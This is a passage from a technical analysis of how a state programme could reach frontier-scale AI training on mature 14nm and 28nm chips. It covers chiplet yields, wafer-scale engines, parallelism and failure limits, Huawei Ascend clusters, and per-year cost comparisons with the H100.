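Suppose a designer splits that large die into four dies of 200 square millimetres each. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 88 large dies, of which 11 would work, or about 353 small ones, of which 210 (59%) would work. Those 210 are enough for 52 packages of four, nearly five times the number of working large dies.

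The improvement comes entirely from testing the small dies before assembly, which lets the factory throw away 200 square millimetres for each fault instead of 800. Without that testing, the chance of getting four good dies would be 0.59 to the fourth power, or 12%, the same as for the large die.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield at 800 mm² | Yield at 200 mm² | Gain from splitting the die |
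|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 82% | 1.8× |
| 0.26 | 12% | 59% | 4.8× |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 37% | 20× |

Chiplets raise yield less on an established 14nm or 28nm line than on a new one, because the established line has fewer defects. A hidden fab with inexperienced staff would gain the most. Huawei seems to have used smaller dies to improve yield on its more advanced process. Epoch AI considers this the likely reason that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the Ascend 910C had two of about 665.

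The formula underestimates how many AI accelerator dies are usable, however, because each die consists of many identical blocks and a manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones. NVIDIA designed the H100's die with 144 processing blocks and sells the top version with 132 in use. A hidden programme could do the same, which would make large dies less wasteful and reduce the advantage of splitting them into smaller ones.

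Assembly failures offset some of the gain. If each of four dies attached successfully 99% of the time, 96% of the packages would work. If a package had twelve parts, such as four logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each attached successfully 98% of the time, only 78% would work. Every failed package also wastes the good parts inside it.

Sending data between dies also takes a modest amount of extra energy. Links inside a package typically use between 0.5 and 2 picojoules per bit, so 1 TB/s of traffic would use 4 to 16 watts. NVIDIA's two-die Blackwell has links for 10 TB/s, which would use 40 to 160 watts at the same energy per bit. Dividing the work carefully keeps most traffic within each die, but a package of many small, slow dies has more boundaries for data to cross than one with two fast dies.

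### A whole wafer as one chip

The American company Cerebras took the idea of switching off faulty blocks much further. Its first Wafer Scale Engine, released in 2019, is a single square chip of 46,225 mm², cut from a TSMC 16nm wafer. It has 1.2 trillion transistors and 400,000 small cores, each with its own memory.

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of that size would contain about 46 defects, so the yield formula gives practically no chance of a perfect one. But each core occupies only about a tenth of a square millimetre, so 46 defects disable roughly 46 cores. Cerebras included about 4,000 spare cores, 1% more than it needed, and spare links that route data around the faulty ones. Even a poor process with five times as many defects would use up only a small part of the spare cores.

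The Cerebras engine has 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory, with a combined bandwidth of 9,000 TB/s. That removes the bandwidth problem but leaves little capacity. At the ten bytes per parameter that Gopher needed, 18 gigabytes would hold a model of 1.8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, leaving no room for intermediate results. Cerebras later developed a way to keep the parameters in external memory and stream them through the wafer, which removes the capacity limit if the outside connection is fast enough.

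The system draws up to 20 kilowatts, of which about 15 reach the chip. At 0.8 volts, the usual supply for a 16nm process, that is almost 19,000 amperes. Cerebras had to feed the current in through the back of the assembly, across the whole wafer, and put a water-cooled plate on the front. The chip produces less than half as much heat per square millimetre as an H100, so cooling is a smaller problem than supplying so much current and holding together a wafer and a circuit board that expand by different amounts as they warm up.

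In 2020, researchers from Cerebras and a US government laboratory solved a fluid-flow problem on the engine at 0.86 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a third of its peak. Its peak is therefore about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, equivalent to about 2.6 H100s, but it has 57 times the silicon area of one H100. At 30% utilisation, one engine would take about 40 years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP. Forty engines could do it in about a year if the programme could divide the work efficiently among them.

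Newer wafers do better, mainly because they use newer transistors. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Cerebras's current CS-3 system with GPUs in *The xPU-athalon*. They calculated from the manufacturers' specifications that the CS-3 would need 54% of an H100's power for the same peak speed and deliver roughly the same speed per square millimetre. They also found that a wafer greatly reduces the energy used for communication, because more of the data stays on the silicon.

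That saving doesn't carry over directly to 16nm. The first engine's system uses about 7.7 picojoules per operation at its peak, compared with 2.4 for a V100. The Cerebras figure includes cooling and power conversion, which the V100's doesn't, but those account for only a quarter of the total. A wafer built today for matrix arithmetic would be more efficient, but nobody has shown that it would beat ordinary 14nm dies by enough to justify the engineering.

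In 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a related design called Zhejiang, a 22nm processor that joins 16 chiplets with a total of 256 cores. The team proposed extending it to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores, which would make it nearly the size of a wafer. Zhejiang is evidence that Chinese researchers can join many mature-node dies, but its cores are general-purpose, so it does not show that they have a machine ready to train AI models.

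### What still depends on the transistors

The table compares ways of reaching one H100's peak 16-bit speed on a 14nm or 16nm process, using the central estimates.

| Hardware | Logic area (mm²) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, 5nm class | 814 | 700 |
| Five separate 14nm chips | about 4,000 | about 2,000 |
| One package of twenty 14nm chiplets | about 4,000 | about 2,000, plus links between dies |
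| Two DF1000s | not published | about 2,000; 500 at Wei's claimed efficiency |
| Two-fifths of a first-generation Cerebras wafer | about 18,000 | about 7,600 |

Packaging can combine five weak chips into one strong one, but the fab still has to make five times as much silicon and the operator has to supply nearly three times the power. Bonded memory removes the bandwidth limit, which may help memory-bound work more than faster transistors would. The benefit is much smaller in a large training run, which spends most of its time on arithmetic.

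Huawei has some evidence that stacking can save more energy than this. It plans to fold logic circuits across two bonded layers, which shortens the wires within the processor. Epoch AI reports that Huawei claims 41% less power for its 2026 phone chip. If a 14nm accelerator achieved the same saving, its energy per operation would fall from 2.8 times the H100's to about 1.7 times.

But a phone chip is small and draws perhaps 10 watts, whereas an accelerator draws hundreds, and stacking would trap much of that heat between the layers. A stack also works only if both dies work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, compared with only 1% or 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend accelerator until 2030. An estimate for a hidden 14nm programme should therefore leave the technique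 out of the central case.

The number of chips is a poor measure of such a programme's capacity, since one "chip" could be a 200-square-millimetre die, a DF1000 or an entire wafer. Wafer output and electricity use are harder to disguise through packaging, and an analyst can use the same estimates to convert both into computing capacity whichever design the state chooses.

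## Training across many more, weaker chips

Eight chips that each have one-eighth of an H100's peak speed have the same combined peak speed as one H100. They still train a model more slowly, because they have to exchange data that the single chip would hold in its own memory.

Splitting training across more chips increases the total data they must exchange. A matrix multiplication in training has three dimensions: the height and width of the matrix, and the number of tokens passing through it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) represents each chip's share as a block. The arithmetic grows with the block's volume, and the data exchanged grows with its surface area. Cutting a cube into eight smaller cubes gives each one an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface area. If eight chips, each an eighth as fast as an H100, replace one H100,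 each therefore needs a link a quarter as fast as the H100's, and total traffic doubles.

### Four ways to divide the work

**Data parallelism** splits the training text among groups of chips, each of which holds a complete copy of the model. At the end of every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the parameters, so the traffic between them depends on the size of the model.

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip computes part of a multiplication, and the chips must add up their partial results before the next multiplication can start. This happens several times in every layer, so tensor parallelism needs the fastest links.

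**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model by depth. The first chips hold the first layers and pass their results to the chips that hold the next ones. Little data moves between chips, but they are idle for part of each training step. Work passes forward through the chips and then back, so the last chips are idle at the start and end of the step, and the first chips are idle in the middle.

**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chip that holds its expert, then to the next layer's expert. The messages are small but very frequent.

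Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the total traffic for each method, counted in numbers sent per training step:

| Method | What it splits | When chips exchange data | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tokens | Once per step | 2N(D − 1) |
| Tensor | Matrices | Several times per layer | about 8bL√(wfT) |
| Pipeline | Layers | At each boundary between stages | 2bw(P − 1) |
| Expert | Experts | At each layer | 2bw(L − 1)(E − 1)/E |

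N is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in a step, L the number of layers, and w and f the two widths of the model's matrices. D, T, P and E are the numbers of parts each method makes. The tensor formula applies when T is large.

Large runs combine the methods, and engineers match each one to the available links. Assigning machines at random in a 512-GPU cluster can also cause network congestion that slows training two- to threefold, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

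### One model on H100s and V100s

The basic test of a cluster is the ratio between the time its chips spend computing and the time they spend exchanging data. For data parallelism, with 16-bit numbers, it is:

**compute time ÷ communication time = 1.5 × tokens per group × link speed ÷ machine speed**

Link speed is measured in bytes per second and machine speed in FLOP/s. Model size cancels out because a larger model increases the bytes to send and the FLOP to compute in proportion.

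The two clusters below have the same combined peak, about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Each trains a model the size of GPT-3 with a batch of 4 million tokens, the number processed before each update. Each machine has eight chips, with the link speeds given in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. At Gopher's ten bytes per parameter, the model needs 1.75 terabytes of memory, which fits in four H100 machines or eight V100 machines (the version with 32 gigabytes per chip).

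| | H100 cluster | V100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Link speed per machine (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 50 |
| Groups, each with a full copy of the model | 32 | 128 |
| Tokens per group per step | 125,000 | 31,250 |
| Compute time per step at peak speed (seconds) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Data-parallel exchange per step (seconds) | 0.44 | 1.75 |
| Ratio | 9.5 | 2.3 |

A V100 machine has an eighth of the H100 machine's computing speed and an eighth of its link speed, so the two speeds are in the same proportion. The ratio of communication time to computing time is still four times worse because the V100 cluster has four times as many groups, and each gets through its smaller share of the tokens sooner. If the chips could not compute while exchanging data, the H100s would lose about 10% of their time and the V100s about 30%. Good software avoids much of this loss by sending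 results from one layer while the chips work on another.

Pipelining also becomes less efficient. With *P* stages and *m* batches of work, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (*P* − 1) ÷ (*P* − 1 + *m*) of the time. At GPT-3's sequence length of 2,048 tokens, an H100 group has about 61 sequences to pass through four stages and idles for 5% of the time. A V100 group has 15 sequences for eight stages and idles for 32%. A newer schedule removes the idle time if there are at least 15 sequences for eight stages, and the V100 group has just enough. But that schedule takes about twice the memory, and the older chips are already short of memory.

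Enlarging the batch would ease both problems. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve each update, so the added computing is mostly wasted.

### The bandwidth and latency limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a three-month training run can get before moving data seriously lowers utilisation. They find two limits.

The first limit comes from bandwidth. Each machine needs a block of work large enough that the arithmetic takes at least as long as the communication. By the paper's formula, both V100 and H100 machines need a block of the matrix about 26,000 numbers wide. A given model therefore divides into a similar number of useful blocks on either machine, but the V100 machine takes eight times as long to process each one. Adding machines beyond that number makes the blocks too small, and the extra chips spend their time on communication.

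The limit is defined as the training run size at which utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip sustains. Larger runs are still possible, but efficiency gradually declines. In simulation, V100 clusters reached this limit at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for ordinary models and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. H100 clusters reached it at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, respectively.

The second limit is latency, the fixed delay before a multiplication or a message can finish. Layers and training steps must run in sequence, so these delays add up no matter how many chips the cluster has. With a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, latency starts to slow training at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP and rules out any three-month run above roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

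Chip speed doesn't appear in the latency formula, so slower chips face the same limit if their networks respond as quickly. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the delay. Even if a hidden programme's network and software took ten times as long to respond, latency would start to matter only at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Bandwidth is much less forgiving. Combining the equations in the paper gives:

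**bandwidth limit ∝ link speed⁴ × memory bandwidth² × training time² ÷ machine speed⁴**

This is why the new 14nm reference chip could do worse than a V100 if its designers neglected the network. Eight-chip machines with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth per chip, but only the V100 machine's links, would reach the limit at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a three-month run. Either doubling the link speed or extending the run to a year would raise that limit sixteenfold, to about 10²⁸ FLOP. A 14nm process does not rule out fast links. Dongfang Suanxin claims 900 GB/s for each DF1000.

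The three smaller reference workloads, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, are well below the limits for both chips. The largest, 10²⁷ FLOP, is within a factor of three of the simulated V100 limit and could exceed the limit for a 14nm cluster with poor links. At that scale, the number of chips needed would be a more serious obstacle, since completing 10²⁷ FLOP in three months would occupy a million V100s even at full speed.

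These limits are uncertain by an order of magnitude or two, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress. The largest unknown is how fast the critical batch size grows with model size. Under a more generous published estimate of that growth, the H100 limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The simulation also optimistically assumes that chips never fail and that the cluster has enough memory to avoid recalculating intermediate results. The memory assumption is more realistic for a very large cluster, which has plenty of memory in total, than for a few thousand older chips.

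### Failures

A training run normally stops when any of its chips or links fails. If each chip fails at a fixed average rate, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between interruptions. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. Five years is about 44,000 hours, and dividing by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

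Real training runs fail at a similar rate per chip. 陶's *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 419 times in 54 days. That is one interruption every three hours, or one per chip every five to six years.

To limit the damage, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state. After a failure it restarts from the latest one and repeats the work since then. *MoFa* (2025) counts the total duration of a run as useful training plus start-up, recovery and checkpoint saving. Leaving out the initial start-up, the useful share of time is approximately:

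**useful share = (M − τ/2) ÷ (M + R) × τ ÷ (τ + s)**

*M* is the average running time between interruptions, *τ* the time between checkpoints, *s* the time to save one and *R* the time to restart. On average, a failure destroys half the work done between two checkpoints. A good choice for *τ* is the square root of 2*sM*. The table uses the failure rate from Llama 3.1's training and assumes that saving a checkpoint takes one minute.

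| Chips | Time between interruptions | Time between checkpoints | Useful share, 10-minute restart | Useful share, 2.5-hour restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5 hours | 17 minutes | 83% | 44% |
| 200,000 | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 41% | 6% |

Both restart times come from *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators early in their service life. When operators restarted failed jobs by hand, each restart took 2.52 hours on average. Four months later, software that detected faults and restarted jobs automatically had cut this to under ten minutes.

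With 200,000 chips, even a ten-minute restart is too long. To get back to 83%, the programme would have to save in six seconds and restart in one minute, ten times faster than in the 20,000-chip case. It would also need spare machines ready to take over.

The Llama 3.1 failure rate may not fit a hidden programme's chips. A simpler, cooler chip without HBM could fail less often than an H100, but one from an inexperienced factory could fail much more often. Slow parts also delay training, because a cluster that exchanges data at every step runs at the speed of its slowest member. *MCCL* reports that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Operators may not notice them quickly because training continues.

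### Huawei's clusters of weaker chips

Huawei is testing on a commercial scale whether many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones. Its clusters test the networking and software this approach needs, but not mature-node chips, because Huawei's chips come from 7nm-class processes and are better than anything a 14nm or 28nm factory could make.

The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Epoch AI reports that any chip can send data to any other at 400 GB/s, using optical links between racks. NVIDIA's comparable system connects only 72 GPUs, at 900 GB/s each, and bandwidth drops to 100 GB/s per GPU for traffic that leaves the rack.

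The larger Atlas clusters of 2026 have less uniform networks. In the Atlas 950, which connects up to 8,192 chips, distant chips share parts of the network that can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how well the system performs when one job runs across all its chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Huawei's own network protocol cuts the delay per hop from two microseconds to 200 nanoseconds.

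TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the size and speed of the next generation. It also reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems. The H100-equivalents below compare each system with the H100 at the same precision, using 16-bit speeds for CloudMatrix and 8-bit speeds for the rest.

| System | Chips | Peak speed (10¹⁸ operations per second) | H100-equivalents |
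|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.27 (16-bit) | about 270 |
| Atlas 950, as exhibited in 2026 | 1,024 | 1 (8-bit) | about 500 |
| Atlas 950, largest version | 8,192 | 8 (8-bit) | about 4,000 |
| Atlas 960, due in 2027 | 4,096 | 8 (8-bit) | about 4,000 |

Epoch AI had listed the Atlas 960 at 15,488 chips, based on Huawei's earlier roadmap. The version Huawei presented in September 2026 is about a quarter of that size.

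Training across many weaker chips takes a lot of electricity. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 drew 3.9 times the power of NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 system for about 1.7 times the peak speed, or 2.3 times the power per operation. The network uses a noticeable part of this power. According to TechNode, new optical parts save more than 550 kilowatts in a 4,096-chip Atlas 960, or over 130 watts per chip. A 14nm cluster would have less efficient processors and would need to connect more of them for the same computing power.

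Measured utilisation starts low and improves a lot with work:

| Source | Hardware | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | 4,000, then 6,000 Ascend chips | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | CloudMatrix 384 system | 11.7% | 34.2% |
| Huawei's claim | 100,000-chip clusters | 20% | 35% |

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes using Huawei chips to train a model comparable to DeepSeek-R1. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a research institute in Shenzhen, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. With the published recipe, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Data and tensor parallelism accounted for 25 percentage points of that, pipeline parallelism for 19 and expert parallelism for 8. The team nearly tripled utilisation by dividing the model differently, coordinating the accelerators better with the host processors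 and rewriting the slowest routines.

The 100,000-chip figure is much weaker evidence. It comes from a Huawei executive's speech, which 李 reports in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (2026) without describing the model or the test.

Communication can take little time when a training job stays on fast links. In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 Ascend 910C chips, and exchanging the divided parameters and their updates took only 2.9% of each step. But they measured just 21 steps, and the chips recalculated intermediate results in 47 of the model's 51 layers to save memory. Links that leave a Huawei system are about ten times slower than those inside it, so a larger cluster would not easily match the 2.9% figure.

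Epoch AI reports that Huawei's engineers also failed to complete a training run when they went to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA. A hidden programme would have fewer outside users to find faults in its software than Huawei has.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training lets groups of chips work separately for longer. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then combine their changes and continue from the shared result. In the original experiments, eight groups that exchanged data every 500 steps matched ordinary training on small language models.

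In the V100 example, exchanging data every 500 steps would cut the average time spent on exchanges from 1.75 seconds per step to 3.5 milliseconds. Alternatively, the programme could keep the average at 1.75 seconds and use links between groups that were 500 times slower, at 0.1 gigabytes per second per machine, which is the speed of an ordinary office network. A verifier therefore can't rule out a joint training run just because two sites lack a fast connection.

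The saving applies only to data parallelism. The eight machines in each group would still exchange pipeline data at every step, and the chips inside each machine would still need very fast links for tensor parallelism. A larger model would need a larger group of well-connected machines. The method does help with failures, since the other groups can keep training if one drops out.

The public evidence comes from runs much smaller than the reference workloads. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 eight-GPU machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a seventeenth of the smallest workload. The machines spent 83% of their time computing, and 96% when all were in the United States. Those figures don't account for any loss in model quality from training in separate groups, and that loss tends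 to grow with the number of groups. The V100 example has 128 groups, so an analyst shouldn't assume that it could use this method without losing quality.

### A utilisation range for mature-node clusters

Estimates for a hidden programme should use delivered utilisation, which counts time lost to failures as well as time lost to communication. It falls as the cluster grows:

| Cluster size | Low | Central | High |
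|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 chips | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 chips | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| More than 100,000 chips | 5% | 10% | 30% |

The top row keeps the range from the 12nm and 16nm runs around 2020. The tuned Ascend results of 30% to 34% support the range's central value. With ten-minute restarts, a cluster of 5,000 chips would lose less than a tenth of its time to failures. A first run with untuned software could fall below the range, like the 11.7% reported in *SLAI T-Rex*.

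In the middle row, a cluster of 80,000 chips with ten-minute restarts would spend about 62% of its time on useful work. If its chips reached 30% utilisation while running, overall utilisation would be just under 20%. The high value assumes that Huawei's claim for 100,000 chips is true and that another team could match it.

The bottom row is mostly judgement, because nobody has published a training run on that many mature-node chips. Its central value assumes that restarts take about a minute. If they took longer, adding chips to a cluster of this size would achieve very little.

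At the central values, a year-long training run on the 14nm reference chips would need about 530 chips for 10²⁴ FLOP, 5,300 for 10²⁵, 79,000 for 10²⁶ and 1.6 million for 10²⁷. From 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the number of chips grows about 300-fold while the compute grows 100-fold.

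## Pricing a unit of computing on older and newer nodes

The 79,000 new 14nm chips needed for a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP have the combined peak speed of about 16,000 H100s. The simplest way to compare their costs is to price one H100-equivalent running for a year:

**cost per year = (chips + servers and network + share of design and factory) ÷ years of use + electricity**

Most published comparisons cover only part of the cost of a unit of computing. Some count only the cost of the silicon, while others start from the price NVIDIA charges, so their results for old nodes can differ even if neither is wrong.

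### CSET's 2020 model

CSET's estimate of a tenfold penalty for older chips came from a model that priced one hypothetical chip on each TSMC process. The chip's 90.7 billion transistors would fill a 610-square-millimetre die at 5nm. According to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), the model gets 71.4 such dies from a wafer, so a 5nm wafer at $16,988 comes to $238 per die. A 16nm or 12nm wafer costs $3,984, or $56 for a die of the same size, but the same transistors would fill about six of those dies, raising the silicon cost to $331.

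CSET then added the cost of design, packaging and testing, and estimated the electricity needed to run the chip for a year. The last two columns below show totals for three years of use.

| Process | Wafer price | Silicon per chip | With design, packaging and testing | Electricity per year | Three-year total | Relative to 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $2,891 | $453 | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 | 7.6× |
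| 16/12nm | $3,984 | $331 | $577 | $622 | $2,443 | 2.4× |
| 7nm | $9,346 | $233 | $421 | $242 | $1,147 | 1.1× |
| 5nm | $16,988 | $238 | $426 | $194 | $1,008 | 1.0× |

Excluding electricity, the 28nm chip costs only 1.7 times as much as the 5nm chip. Electricity makes up 90% of the 28nm chip's total cost over three years, which is why CSET's conclusion depended mainly on running costs.

Buteau, summarising a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, repeats a higher estimate, that leading-node AI chips are about 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones, and warns against treating the ratio as a constant. The figure matches the model's comparison of 5nm with 90nm, a process from 2004, so it doesn't apply to the nodes considered here.

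According to Jones, the model's wafer prices are wrong partly because it applies the same depreciation rate and profit margin to every process. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half. Foundries (contract chipmakers) typically keep some of that saving, so their margins are higher on old processes. A state with a paid-off 28nm line could therefore make wafers for well below the market price.

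### Wafer prices since then

Mature wafers cost about the same as in CSET's model, while the newest have become much more expensive. Live in the Future compiled estimates per wafer from industry analysts and the trade press: $3,000 at 28nm, $4,600 at 16nm, $10,000 at 7nm, $16,000 at 5nm and $30,000 at 2nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that wafers on the next process, 1.6nm, could cost up to $45,000.

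The TSMC wafer prices here are estimates and rumours, since the company negotiates prices privately. Live in the Future puts a 3nm wafer at $20,000, while PhoneArena relays a report of $25,000 to $27,000. The same report describes TSMC's 28nm and older lines as underused, which would help hold down mature-node prices.

### Has the transistor stopped getting cheaper?

For decades, each new process roughly halved the cost of a transistor. An analysis by Google's Milind Shah, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, found that this stopped at 28nm, about a decade before the article. Some buyers had already acted on the same belief. In 2019 Eben Upton, who runs the company behind the low-cost Raspberry Pi single-board computer, said 28nm had the lowest cost per transistor and that he expected this to remain true.

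*Defying Moore* appears to contradict this, since its cost per transistor roughly halves between 12nm and 5nm.

Dividing the wafer prices from Live in the Future by the number of transistors on a wafer gives a rough check. The result depends on whether the calculation uses the foundry's quoted density or the density a real chip achieves. For real chips, the table uses NVIDIA's GM200 (a large 28nm graphics processor from 2015), V100, A100 and H100. The figures don't account for defects or waste at the wafer's edge.

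| Process | Wafer price | Cost per billion transistors, quoted density | Cost per billion transistors, NVIDIA chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $3,000 | $2.77 | $3.19 |
| 16/12nm | $4,600 | $2.25 | $2.51 |
| 7nm | $10,000 | $1.55 | $2.16 |
| 5nm | $16,000 | $1.32 | $2.30 |

At the quoted densities, the cost halves between 28nm and 5nm. On NVIDIA's chips it falls by 28%, mostly in the first step, and hardly changes from 12nm to 5nm. Large chips contain memory, wiring and connections that don't shrink as well as the densest logic, so the right-hand column is the better guide for an AI accelerator.

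This result differs from *Defying Moore* mostly because of wafer prices. In *Defying Moore*, a 5nm wafer costs 2.1 times as much as a 12nm one, compared with 3.5 times in the prices above and 4.3 times in CSET's model. The article's table is based on the scaling equations, which overstate how much circuits shrink, and a news story from April 2019, before TSMC had sold any 5nm wafers. The table is also internally inconsistent. At 3nm, its wafer price of 2.62 times its area of 0.14 gives a transistor cost of 0.37, but the table lists 0.50.

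The cost per transistor may now be rising on newer nodes. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, from April 2026, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5nm and about $11 on TSMC's 1.6nm-class process. These figures are higher than those in the table at least partly because many large dies fail. A state limited to 12nm or 14nm therefore pays little or nothing extra per transistor, but because each transistor is slower, it needs more of them, along with more memory, boards and servers.

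### Why selling prices mislead

Logic dies account for a small part of the cost of a current AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that cost to HBM and $1,100 to packaging. The two logic dies together make up less than 15%, or under $960. Epoch AI also found that memory's share of component spending across NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% to 63% during 2024 and 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13% to 14%.

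NVIDIA's gross margin on the B200, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80%. That implies a price of around $32,000, of which logic accounts for at most 3%. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices and NVIDIA passed on only the added cost, the B200's price would rise by at most 3%.

Comparisons of computing per dollar can reflect sellers' profit margins as much as manufacturing costs. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025. But Epoch AI priced the TPU at about $4,100, which is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the H100 at the $26,000 that NVIDIA's customers paid. Epoch AI notes that this method favors Google's chips. The two chips are nearly the same speed, so the gap comes from the difference in price.

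Margins this large depend on scarcity. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in a May 2026 report that demand for chips had more than offset the price cuts that better efficiency would have brought (CNAS 2026). A state making its own chips would avoid NVIDIA's margin, the largest item in the price of an H100.

Historical comparisons can mislead in a similar way. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, but much of that gain comes from chip design and number formats rather than from better transistors.

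### The three reference chips, step by step

The calculation below first assumes that a state can buy wafers at market prices. The next step adds the costs of the factory and the chip design.

1. **Good dies.** A wafer holds about 63 dies the size of an H100's, allowing for waste at the edge. If 60% are usable, some of them with faulty blocks switched off, a wafer yields 38. That puts each die at about $120 at 14nm or 12nm, $80 at 28nm and $420 at 5nm. The last figure is close to Epoch AI's for one of the B200's two dies.
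2. **Memory.** The B200's 192 gigabytes of HBM cost about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the V100's 32 gigabytes would cost $480, and the calculation gives the new 14nm and 28nm chips the same amount. The H100's 80 gigabytes would cost $1,200.
3. **Packaging, board and testing.** For the B200 these come to roughly $2,500. Scaling by power gives $1,750 for an H100 and about $800 for the older-node chips.
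4. **Servers and network.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware of xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion. That is $35,000 for each of its 200,000 chips, or about $7,000 more than an H100 cost in 2024. The older-node chips need slower links and simpler hosts, so $1,500 each is a reasonable guess.
5. **Electricity.** The energy researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, quoted in w.media's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’*, finds that typical AI servers draw at least 79% more than their accelerators alone. Cooling and power conversion add about 20% in a modern data centre. An H100 therefore needs about 1,500 watts in total, which matches the 300 megawatts that Colossus required. The calculation assumes full power all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

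Multiplying by the number of chips in one H100-equivalent, and spreading the hardware over three years, gives:

| | V100-class, 12nm | New 14nm | New 28nm | H100 at production cost | H100 at 2025 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per H100-equivalent | 7.9 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware per chip, including server and network | $2,900 | $2,900 | $2,860 | $10,400 | $33,000 |
| Hardware per H100-equivalent | $22,900 | $14,300 | $47,100 | $10,400 | $33,000 |
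| Hardware per year | $7,600 | $4,800 | $15,700 | $3,500 | $11,000 |
| Electricity per year | $3,600 | $3,000 | $9,900 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| **Total per year** | **$11,200** | **$7,800** | **$25,600** | **$4,500** | **$12,100** |

A unit of computing costs 1.7 times as much on the new 14nm chip as on an H100 priced at production cost, and 5.7 times as much on the 28nm chip. If the H100 is priced at what NVIDIA charges, computing is cheaper on the 14nm chip and costs about twice as much on the 28nm chip.

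Electricity makes up 39% of the 28nm total, a smaller share than in CSET's model, because CSET left out high-bandwidth memory, servers and networks. Those costs also multiply when a job needs sixteen chips instead of one. The server and network cost is the least reliable figure in the table. Doubling it to $3,000 per chip would add about $2,500 a year at 14nm and $8,200 at 28nm.

The wafer price has little effect on the yearly total, because the die accounts for only about 4% of the hardware cost at 14nm. If wafers cost the state ten times the market price, that total would rise from $7,800 to about $9,600.

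### Adding the design and the factory

A hidden programme can't spread its design costs over millions of chips, as NVIDIA does, and it must also pay for a factory that has no other customers.

Designing a chip costs $63 million at 28nm and $476 million at 5nm, according to figures from the research firm International Business Strategies reported by Leiphone. For 14nm, $150 million is plausible. In a 2017 study of custom chips for data centres, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing an older process is a major way to control this one-off cost, because a custom chip pays off only when designing it costs much less than running the job on the best alternative.

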